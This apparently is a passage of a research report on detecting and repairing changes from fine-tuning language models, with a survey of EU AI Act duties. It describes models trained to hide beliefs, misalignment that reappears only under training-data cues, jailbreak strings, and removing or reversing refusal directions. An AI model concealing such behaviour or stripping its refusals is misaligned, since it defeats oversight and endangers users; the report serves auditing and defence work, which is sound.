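Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but this figure measures misses, because it counts the test models for which a method found nothing useful. For most models, only the top-ranked of the three features had any systematic effect, so an auditor would still have to rule out false leads. The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means equal lengths and 0 or 1 means that only one model has the feature, every reserved feature fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, though identical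 models are the easiest case for a method to correctly find no differences.

Despite its extra training, the crosscoder got grades similar to the Activation Difference Lens's for identifying the purpose of fine-tuning in most kinds of test model, and lower grades for the cat-loving one. Its advantage is that it produces separate features, which people can test one at a time.

### Comparing output probabilities

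Some methods need no access to activations and use logits instead. These are the scores a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, before it picks the next one. Training on cake recipes might raise the score of "baking" in a sentence about football without making the word likely enough to appear there.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such increases. For each token v after a text x, they compute

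Δ_v(x) = ℓ_ft,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

where ℓ is the logit. They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages of web text, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and rank tokens by how often they make the list. If the increases were random and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, any given token would make the list at 0.1% of positions.

Researchers tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about reward models, which score answers during AI training. The model had then been trained to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, and "chocolate" appeared among the top tokens at 12.5% of positions. Another concerned code in the programming language Kotlin, and "Kotlin" appeared at 14.9%. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Human teams had found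 the same task hard, and some failed after tens of hours.

The result is impressive but slightly overstated, since the researchers already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that knowledge would probably follow up "chocolate" but could learn little from "math" or "Tech", which also counted as matches. The list also included words such as "for" and "in". The list identifies only subjects, so an auditor would still have to question the model to find out what it now believes about chocolate. The choice of text also matters, because colour words rose to the top only with multilingual text, which exposed a belief about answers in Spanish.

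Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the same kind of information to generate text. Their method picks each token with a probability proportional to

p_ft^(1+β) / p_base^β

where p_ft and p_base are the two models' probabilities for that token and β is normally 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "the" a probability of 30% and "frozen" 10%, while the original gives them 30% and 1%. The new weights are 0.3²/0.3 = 0.3 for "the" and 0.1²/0.01 = 1 for "frozen", so "frozen" is now more than three times as likely as "the". A cut-off excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's first choice. The researchers start the text with nothing at all or a single word such as "The", and leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, so the model simply continues from there.

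They tested the method on the same 20 false-fact models that Minder's team used. For 16 of them, it averaged at least 4 out of 5 on a scale where a 4 requires two or more exact details, such as a drug's name or a vote count. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42. On models with 1 to 2 billion weights, the new method took 17 seconds and the older one took 48 minutes.

The generated texts also kept mentioning a Dr Elena Rodriguez. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her as an expert and reused her across unrelated subjects, and the fine-tuned models had learned about her along with the intended facts. For the models trained on a false drug approval, she appeared in 56% of the training documents and 48% of the generated texts. For the baking models, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the texts. The method can therefore reveal something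 that nobody meant to teach, but how often it appears in the output is a poor guide to how common it was in the training data.

### When reading the answers is enough

Kempf and colleagues, who detected risky financial advice by comparing two models' answers, also tested whether a sparse autoencoder would spot differences better than a language model. They had a third model read the answers and used its autoencoder to find features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Neither method looked inside the models being compared.

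The language model and the autoencoder were about equally accurate, but the language model's descriptions were easier to use. Both methods revealed undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the language model's description, the newer preview used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder's output showed more frequent pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

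Minder's team also studied a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice, and examining its internals revealed much the same problem as reading its answers. A firm should therefore start by comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, which takes less effort.

Like the language model, the autoencoder failed to find the Gemma model's hidden assumption that its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues did not test whether internal access would have helped. It might have, because the Qwen model's preference for cats was detectable in its activations even on text unrelated to animals.

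### From planted quirks to ordinary fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues doubt that their success rate applies to ordinary fine-tuning. When they mixed general web text into the false-fact training data, the traces became much fainter, even with only a tenth as much web text as original data. With equal amounts, no agent had an average score above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few traces or none, and training that adapted models to a particular field left partial traces.

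Diff Mining outperformed the Activation Difference Lens on every mixture of training data Kocher's team tried, up to twice as much web text as false-fact documents, though all these tests used versions of one small Qwen model trained on the baking facts. Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama on four existing collections of reasoning questions. Their method identified all four, even when they trained the model on a mixture, but for three of the collections it failed to detect when the training answers included written-out reasoning. The uniformly formatted questions in these collections are also much tidier than a company's records.

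Another problem is that most of these benchmarks test whether a tool can identify what the training was about, which a firm that has fine-tuned Llama on clinical letters already knows. Its letters are fairly uniform, so they would probably leave clear traces, but a list headed by "patient" and "discharge" would add nothing to what the firm knows. The firm needs to find unintended changes, which may be much fainter than the intended one. Superficial changes can also fill the results. When Kempf's team looked for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, they found mainly formatting.

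The fictional Dr Rodriguez and the refusal feature show that the tools can detect unintended changes. But nobody can calculate a success rate from these studies, because nobody has a complete list of the unintended changes. The published rates are more relevant to a hospital that wants to check what its supplier trained a model on than to one looking for unintended changes.

### Explaining the change itself

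Knowing that a model has changed does not explain why it behaves differently. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining the old and new models separately, then comparing the explanations, will not explain this either. It calls for an explanation of the change itself, starting from both models and the training that connects them. This explanation should identify what changed inside the model, show that this caused the new behaviour, and rule out changes that any fine-tuning would have produced.

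Their main example is a small Qwen model that they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Before fine-tuning, the model recommended urgent care for 29% of 93 prompts describing emergencies. Fine-tuning lowered that rate by more than 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 29 points).

To check whether the content of the advice caused the change, they fine-tuned a second copy, which they call a placebo, in the same way on correct advice. Its rate did not change significantly. A firm could use the same control to separate the effects of its data from the effects of fine-tuning itself, although few firms have a corrected version of their dataset.

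Researchers used a standard tool to measure how much each word in a prompt about a mild headache influenced the fine-tuned model's answer, and it picked out "headache". Comparing the scores from before and after fine-tuning showed that the influence of "mild" had grown most. The two models' activations differed most at the third-to-last layer. Copying the original model's activations at that layer into the fine-tuned model made it recommend urgent care 11.8 percentage points more often. The reverse swap made the original model recommend it 18.3 points less often, and a swap at an early layer had no significant effect.

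The swaps are good evidence that the later layer carries part of the change. Comparing the models also revealed features that training had suppressed. Of the 20 features whose activity changed most, eight had become less active. None of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone who studied that model alone would have missed them.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that testing is not enough because tests describe a change without helping anyone anticipate the next one. Their example only partly supports this, since it shows where someone could intervene in this model but does not predict what further training would do. They also began with a change they had deliberately caused and knew how to measure. Before a firm could explain why its model recommends urgent care less often, it would have to discover the change, perhaps through tests or one of the comparison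 methods.

### Which comparisons can a customer run?

Each method requires some access to both the original and the fine-tuned model, so a firm that downloads an open-weight model should keep an unmodified copy. In the table, hosted services are assumed to return answers and, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, as commercial services typically do.

| Method | Needed from both models | Customer of a hosted service | Firm holding open weights | Provider running the service |
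|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Answers to the same prompts | Yes, while the original is available | Yes | Yes |
| Diff Mining and the text-generation method | Scores for every token in the vocabulary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations, and the ability to alter them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delta-Crosscoder | The same, plus training on some 200 million tokens | No | If it can afford the computing | Yes |
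| Placebo fine-tuning | A second fine-tuned copy | Yes, but it can compare only answers | Yes | Yes, given suitable data |

A customer could not make up for the missing scores by asking for more answers. Suppose "chocolate" has a probability of 1 in 100,000 at some point in a text about football. The customer would need about 100,000 samples to see the word there once. At that rate, covering the 30,000 points that Diff Mining uses would take about 3 billion samples for each model, and measuring whether the probability had risen would take many more.

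Ciaperoni and colleagues consider what can be explained without access to a model's internals. Outsiders can identify the kinds of prompt on which behaviour changed, but not the layers responsible. They can vary prompts instead of swapping activations, though this supports narrower claims about causes. To find out when during training a change began, they need intermediate checkpoints, which the provider may not release.

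The provider of a hosted service can run every comparison in the table and holds the customer's uploaded data. It could run Diff Mining on each fine-tuned model and send the customer the list without disclosing any weights. The customer, who knows the intended use, would then have to judge which entries matter.

A hospital that buys a finished product is usually worse placed than either of them. It cannot even compare the product's answers with the original model's unless the supplier identifies that model and it is still available.

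## How far can providers and deployers control a fine-tuned model?

An organisation can control a model without being able to explain it fully. Depending on its access to the model, it can choose the training data, restrict what training may change, repair the weights afterwards, or limit what an application can do with the model's answers.

| Control | Customer of a hosted service | Firm holding open weights | Hospital that buys a finished tool |
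|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Yes, but without measuring its effect on the weights | Yes | No |
| Constraining training | Only through settings the provider offers | Yes | No |
| Repairing the weights | Only by training again | Yes | No |
| Permissions, filters and human review | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its own systems and staff |
| Returning to an earlier version | Only while the provider keeps it running | Yes, if it kept a copy | Depends on the supplier |

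The provider of a hosted service could apply the first three controls for its customers, because it holds the weights and the uploaded data.

### Choosing the training data

A firm often has more examples than it needs. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, propose a way to choose a subset that teaches the task with little effect on other behaviour. The firm supplies a small target set that shows the skill it wants, and a reference set of prompts that the model should keep answering as before. The method first calculates the best small change to the weights, Δθ:

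maximise −g · Δθ, subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the target set, so −g · Δθ is the expected improvement. The matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the answers to the reference prompts. The firm sets ρ, its budget for such drift, and ε limits the size of the step. When both limits apply, the best step is proportional to

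−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where α is the number that makes the step use up the drift budget exactly. Suppose two weights help the task equally, but changing the first causes 25 times as much drift. With α = 1, the best step moves the second weight 13 times as far as the first. The method then picks the training examples whose combined gradients come closest to this step.

The researchers used the method to pick a quarter of 2,000 medical exam questions for training OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Training on these questions raised accuracy on a separate medical exam by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for a random quarter. It lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test by 3.8 points instead of 6.9. This protection therefore removed about half the accuracy gain. Of the candidate medical questions, 77% improved performance on the task partly through changes that also affected the reference answers.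 Among conversations offering emotional support, the figure was 8%, and the method improved scores on the task, maths and general knowledge.

The method protects only what the reference set covers. If a software firm includes truthfulness and fair treatment but leaves out refusals, it has no reason to expect its clinical model to keep refusing.

### Constraints during training

A firm can also keep all its data and restrict how training uses it. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combine two restrictions. For the first, they run harmful prompts through the original model and record the inputs to one matrix in a layer, W, while the model refuses. If X contains those inputs, the aim is to allow only changes ΔW for which

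ΔW X = 0

The matrix then gives the same output for those inputs as before, because (W + ΔW)X = WX. For example, suppose a matrix receives two numbers, and the second is always zero when the model refuses. Training can change the weights that multiply the second number, but must not change the weights that multiply the first. In a real model no direction is completely unused, so the method finds the directions in which the recorded inputs vary least and projects every update onto them.

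This is not enough on its own, because training also changes other parts of the model, which may change the inputs the matrix receives. The second restriction therefore uses a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to refusal. During training, the model also processes harmful prompts, and the loss penalizes those features for becoming more or less active than they were originally.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three harmless tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news stories and solving maths problems. The table gives averages across the three tasks, in per cent.

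| Model | Harmful answers, ordinary training | Harmful answers, constrained training | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5 | 10.8 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 9.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 24.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.2 | 10.1 | 90.7 | 91.6 |

Adding safety examples to the training data is a much simpler defence. It lowered Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 19.4% but cut its task accuracy to 65.5%. The constrained models did about as well as the others on a test of ordinary instructions, so they were not refusing everything.

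However, the restrictions do not hold under all conditions. In a separate test with five passes through the data, the rate of harmful answers from constrained models rose from 35% to 68% as the researchers raised the learning rate. Most of the harmful requests were explicit, and nobody has tried the method on much larger models. A customer of a hosted service can use it only if the provider builds it in.

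### Repair after training

A firm that has already trained its model, or downloaded one that somebody else trained, needs a repair. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, make one that can serve many models from the same family:

1. Take a model with intact safety training and deliberately weaken a copy of it.
2. Train a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes the weakened copy behave like the intact model again.
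3. Keep the adapter only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones.
4. Add the adapter to a fine-tuned model, and use a few safety examples to adjust its strength in each layer.

For each layer, the repaired weights are

W_repaired = W_tuned + α ΔW_safe

where ΔW_safe stays fixed and α is a single number. The firm therefore needs to fit only one number per layer each time it retrains its model.

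The researchers fine-tuned five small models on four tasks, repaired them, and sent harmful requests from three collections to the original, fine-tuned and repaired versions. On average, the original models gave harmful answers to 32.2% of the requests, the fine-tuned models to 39.9% and the repaired models to 28.4%. Average task accuracy was 90.06% before the repair and 90.12% after it. The benefit varied by model, with harmful answers falling by 21.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 4.4 for Llama 3 8B.

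For Qwen2.5 7B, two judges both found that repair reduced harmful answers, but their estimates of the remaining risk differed widely. The main judge rated about 43% of the fine-tuned models' answers harmful before repair and about 32% after. A second judge, which rated a sample of 2,400 answers at each stage, rated 3.3% harmful before repair and 0.5% after. A hospital could not tell from these figures whether a repaired model would comply with one harmful request in three or one in 200.

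Steady accuracy does not rule out side effects from the repair. All four tasks ask for a label or a short answer, so they would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests. An older repair method, SafeMERGE, also left accuracy unchanged in the SafeGene experiments, but when another team applied it to different models, refusals of harmless instructions rose by 11 to 19 percentage points.

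### Repair without retraining

That other team, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, developed a repair called SPECTRA that needs no further training. They calculate a refusal direction r, which is the difference between the original model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then strengthen that direction in the fine-tuned model's weights:

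W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

The matrix Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. A layer that used to output h now outputs h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh. When h has little in common with the usual response to harmful prompts, β is close to zero and the output barely changes.

The researchers tested the method on medical, legal and financial models published by others. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, first for general requests to which an attacker had added an optimised string of text, then for plain requests in the model's own field.

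| Model | Optimised attack, before | Optimised attack, after | Own field, before | Own field, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 31 | 6 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2, legal | 66 | 43 | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2, financial | 62 | 47 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 36 | 0 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2, financial | 66 | 1 | 71.8 | 7.0 |

Accuracy on medical questions did not change, and refusals of 1,000 harmless instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. Those instructions were general, so a hospital would need to check borderline cases, such as a doctor asking what dose of a drug is fatal. The financial model fine-tuned from Llama 2 improved little, and two of the other attacks on it worked exactly as often as before.

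SPECTRA takes the fewest resources to apply of these methods, but it still requires the weights of both models and some adjustment for each. Constraining the training is attractive to a firm that controls it, because this may prevent the damage. Other firms can only repair the model afterward. The published results can't establish which method is safest, because each team used its own models, requests and judges.

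### When good behaviour depends on the context

All these results come from tests, and a model may pass a test only because the prompts do not resemble its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the flawed data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and changing the training prompts. In most of their experiments, the models showed little or no misalignment on the usual test questions, but it returned when the researchers added a cue from the training data.

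In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In the following experiments, the flawed data was insecure code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

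| Remedy | Model | Usual questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with 80% harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | An instruction to format the answer as a Python string |
| Training on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards | GPT-4o | About 0.1% or less | 0.41% | The same |
| Giving a legitimate reason for the code in each training prompt | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% | A question presented as class material |

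The last row qualifies the earlier finding that insecure code does no harm when the user has a good reason to request it, although GPT-4o remained almost unaffected, at 0.3% with the same cue.

The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, in which every training example includes an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, to make the model less likely to learn it as a general habit. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction in training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a test used the answer format of those 90 examples. With the instruction in training, nine of ten runs produced models that almost never did so. But when the researchers included the instruction in the test prompts, nearly every answer named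 Hitler. Some models also named Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", so someone looking for triggers could not rely on a prompt's meaning to tell whether it would set off the behaviour.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude. Claude's training differs from most of these experiments because the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues found that both features usually reduced the problem but did not remove it.

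The remedies are still worth using. The 0.41% in the table amounts to about ten answers out of 2,400. But the remedies make a clean test less reassuring. The cues resemble the training data, and a firm usually fine-tunes a model on data similar to what it will handle in use. If some of the clinical letters were flawed, misbehaviour would be most likely in prompts that look like clinical letters. The software firm should therefore put general safety questions into the format and wording of its own data, but a hospital that has never seen the data would have to guess the cues.

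Access to a model's activations may help in finding prompts that bring back suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts do this more strongly when the model's internal representations of them are similar to its representation of the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicted the strength of the effect better than similarity between the texts did. However, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that there is still no reliable certificate that a model remains aligned after local fine-tuning, and recommends a fixed set of safety tests after every update.

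### Showing the model good answers in the same context

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) offers an explanation and a partial remedy. If every training prompt about medicine has a bad answer and all the good answers are about other subjects, the model can reduce its loss by learning to give bad answers in medical contexts. Adding more good answers on other subjects won't correct this, because the training data still has no good answers about medicine.

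Their method takes opening sentences from the training prompts, such as a patient's description of a symptom, and attaches them to unrelated harmless requests with good answers. They tested it on Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on bad security, legal and medical advice. In each case they added safety examples equal to 20% of the original data, then asked the model general questions that opened with one sentence about the subject.

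| Training data | Misaligned answers with ordinary safety examples | Misaligned answers with ContextLift |
|---|---|---|
| Bad security advice | 18.9% | 2.6% |
| Bad legal advice | 41.9% | 6.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 58.2% | 12.8% |

Repeating the safety examples without the added sentences did not help, which supports the explanation. The method did not measurably reduce performance on four harmless tasks. It changes only the training file, so even a customer of a hosted service could probably use it.

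The treatment only limits how far the bad behaviour spreads. When asked directly for medical advice, the treated model still gave misaligned answers 98.6% of the time, so a firm with bad medical data has to correct the data as well. Mai and Kaczér also warn that a low rate of misaligned answers with their cues does not show that a model is safe, because other cues may trigger them.

### Limits around the model

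Since no change to the weights guarantees how a model will behave, an organisation might do better to limit what the application can do. A hospital can restrict its discharge tool to one patient's record at a time, let it write only drafts, and give it no way to send them. These limits hold whatever fine-tuning has done to the model, even if a cue triggers hidden behaviour, and ordinary software engineers can check them.

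This argument is strong when the harm comes from an action. A model that cannot send email cannot leak a record by email, however misaligned it is. The argument is much weaker when the harm lies in the content. Writing a letter with the wrong dose requires the same permissions as writing one with the right dose, so the hospital needs a way to detect the error.

Filters and human reviewers can catch a model's errors, but less reliably than their separate success rates suggest. Suppose the model makes 100 serious errors in 100,000 letters, a filter catches half of them and a doctor catches 90%. If the filter and the doctor miss errors independently, five get through. If the filter catches only obvious errors that the doctor would have noticed anyway, ten get through, the same number as without the filter. A doctor who has read hundreds of sound letters may also start to skim. Fluent, plausible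 errors are the hardest for both to catch, and only a better model can prevent them from being written.

Limits also reduce a tool's usefulness. A hospital gains little from a discharge tool if checking a letter takes as long as writing one. Permissions should take priority for tools that can act, such as by sending messages or changing records. For tools that mainly advise, model quality matters at least as much as permissions. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend combining SafeGene with human evaluation, monitoring and field-specific safeguards.

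### When the provider changes or withdraws a hosted model

Customers of a hosted service depend on controls that they did not design and may not be able to inspect. For example, OpenAI gave Dubiński and colleagues access to fine-tuning without safety filters, which ordinary customers do not get. A provider can also alter a service's behaviour without changing the weights. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games by changing two settings.

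A deployer can watch for such changes by sending the service the same prompts every day. A hundred prompts would usually reveal a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 10%, but not a rise that still leaves failures rare.

If the provider withdraws the model, the customer cannot return to the old version or transfer the fine-tuning to a new one. A LoRA adapter adjusts one particular set of weights, and the customer does not hold the adapter. The customer can keep its training data, its test prompts and a record of the old model's answers, which make it quicker to train and test a replacement. Permissions and review procedures also carry over, which is another reason to develop them. A hospital that cannot tolerate an interruption needs a way to write discharge letters without the tool.

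### When the weights are public

With open weights, the provider loses control. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted about 2,700 published models derived from four small base models. The original developers cannot update or recall any of them, and an organisation that downloads one often doesn't know how its maker trained it.

Han and Takahashi treat this as a supply-chain problem in which the deployer must choose to release the model, block it or patch it first. Their patch resembles SPECTRA, but it comes as a separate file that an operator can attach to any model derived from the same base, and remove if it causes trouble. They tested it on a variety of models, including some whose makers had deliberately removed the models' tendency to refuse requests.

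Eight models derived from Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety than Meta's safety-trained version, and the patch raised their scores by 8.5 points. The safety scores of four models derived from Qwen3 1.7B had not fallen on average, but their scores for accepting harmless requests had dropped by 20.1 points. A patch that strengthens refusals is a poor remedy for a model that already refuses too much, so a deployer has to measure both safety and acceptance of harmless requests before using such a patch.

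A patch also protects only people who choose to attach the file, and a user can reverse the sign in the formula to weaken refusals instead of strengthening them. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which removing the refusal direction from Qwen chat models made up to about 80% of harmful requests succeed. If Meta published a better patch for Llama, the hospital's supplier would still have to hear about it, test it on clinical letters and install it.

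## How does regulation divide duties between providers, modifiers and deployers?

Whether Meta has to tell the hospital's supplier anything about Llama is partly a legal question. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, has the most detailed rules on this. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives opacity as one reason for it. People often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether a recruiter or a benefits office treated someone unfairly.

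### Roles under the EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are the products that companies build around models. It calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". It also defines "deployer" more narrowly than usual, as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A software firm that builds a tool on someone else's model is therefore the provider of a system under the Act, not a deployer.

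Most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring people for credit. For example, a software firm might fine-tune Llama on past loan decisions and sell the resulting tool to a bank.

| Role in the Act | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Meta | Document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
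| Provider of a model with systemic risk (Article 55) | Meta, for its largest models | Also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | The software firm | Manage risks, test and document the system, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | The bank | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents |

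The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale.

A company can also move from one role to another. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system in any of three ways:

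1. It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies such a system.
3. It changes the purpose of another system so that the use becomes high-risk.

The third could apply to a bank that has not trained a model or changed any weights. If its staff start using a general chat assistant to score loan applicants, the bank takes on a provider's duties.

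The second depends on what a modification does. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A small amount of fine-tuning could meet that definition if it made a lending tool less accurate or more discriminatory. The bank would have to test the tool to find out. In June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on how to apply the rule.

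### What information has to pass downstream

Model providers have to prepare two sets of documents. The first is for the regulator, on request, and includes how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The second is for firms that build the model into their own systems, and should help them understand what the model can and cannot do. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, it covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and technical requirements, and how the provider sourced and selected the training data.

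The Act therefore gives the regulator a clearer right to the test results than it gives the software firm, which has to decide which tests to repeat after fine-tuning. A firm that thinks a model provider has broken the rules can complain to the AI Office, but it has to give reasons, which is difficult when it needs the missing information to make its case.

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the original provider's duty to help when someone turns an existing system into a new high-risk one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and it makes breaches subject to fines.

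Known failure modes are among the most useful things a provider can disclose, but the provider knows them from the original version, and fine-tuning may have added others. A provider can also avoid this duty to disclose altogether by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general chat assistant could include this restriction in its terms of use with a single sentence.

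This duty applies to the original provider of a system, so it doesn't cover Meta when it supplies only the weights of Llama. Another paragraph does cover Meta, because it requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The software firm could use this requirement to ask Meta for test results, though a small firm has little bargaining power with a company of Meta's size.

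### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare either set of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Under this exemption, a modifier loses the right to documentation written for firms in its position.

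Many open-weight models don't qualify. The Commission doesn't consider a licence open-source if it requires large companies to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Alibaba released Qwen3 8B under a standard open-source licence, so that model probably qualifies.

The exemption does not cover the written agreement required for high-risk systems. In theory, a firm that builds a lending tool on Qwen3 8B needs an agreement with Alibaba, even though it may have downloaded the model without contacting the company. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend template contract terms, which might help, but it does not specify how the firm would get Alibaba to sign.

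### Dates and enforcement after the Digital Omnibus

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models released from that day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before August |
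| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A system that meets an official standard counts as complying with the corresponding rules, so companies can use the standards to work out what is enough to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

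The Omnibus adds a duty to disclose known failure modes and lets banks and other deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. These are real changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the EU has only bought time, which is a fair description of the new deadlines. Seth and colleagues found that a credit-risk model gave more discriminatory answers after fine-tuning. A bank may need sensitive data to check whether its own tool treats customers differently, but the law doesn't require this check.

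The delay also leaves gaps in how the rules cover this section's examples. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply. The bank's tool will be exempt from the high-risk rules if it is on the market before 2 December 2027, unless its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on another year's loans would count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were on the market earlier. The hospital's discharge tool may not be high-risk if it only drafts letters and does not count as a medical device.

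Enforcement against model providers has begun. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and order a model off the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information is itself an offence, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Under draft rules from October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a limit of ten years, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

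Supervision is divided too. The AI Office supervises Meta as the provider of the model, while national authorities supervise the software firm and the bank. If the lending tool discriminates, the national authority can investigate the tool, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on the underlying model.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

The Act doesn't specify how much someone has to change a general-purpose model to become the provider of a new one. The European Commission answered this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

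The principle is that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, the Commission uses computing power:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

Here C_orig is the number of calculations used to train the original model and C_mod is the number used to modify it. Providers often keep the first number secret. If the modifier doesn't know it and can't estimate it, one of two fixed thresholds applies instead:

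- a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, if the original model has systemic risk
- a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² calculations, if it does not

Both replacement thresholds are usually lower than the original, because most models in the two classes took more than 10²⁵ and 10²³ calculations to train, respectively. A provider that keeps its model's training calculations secret can therefore make its customers more likely to count as providers themselves.

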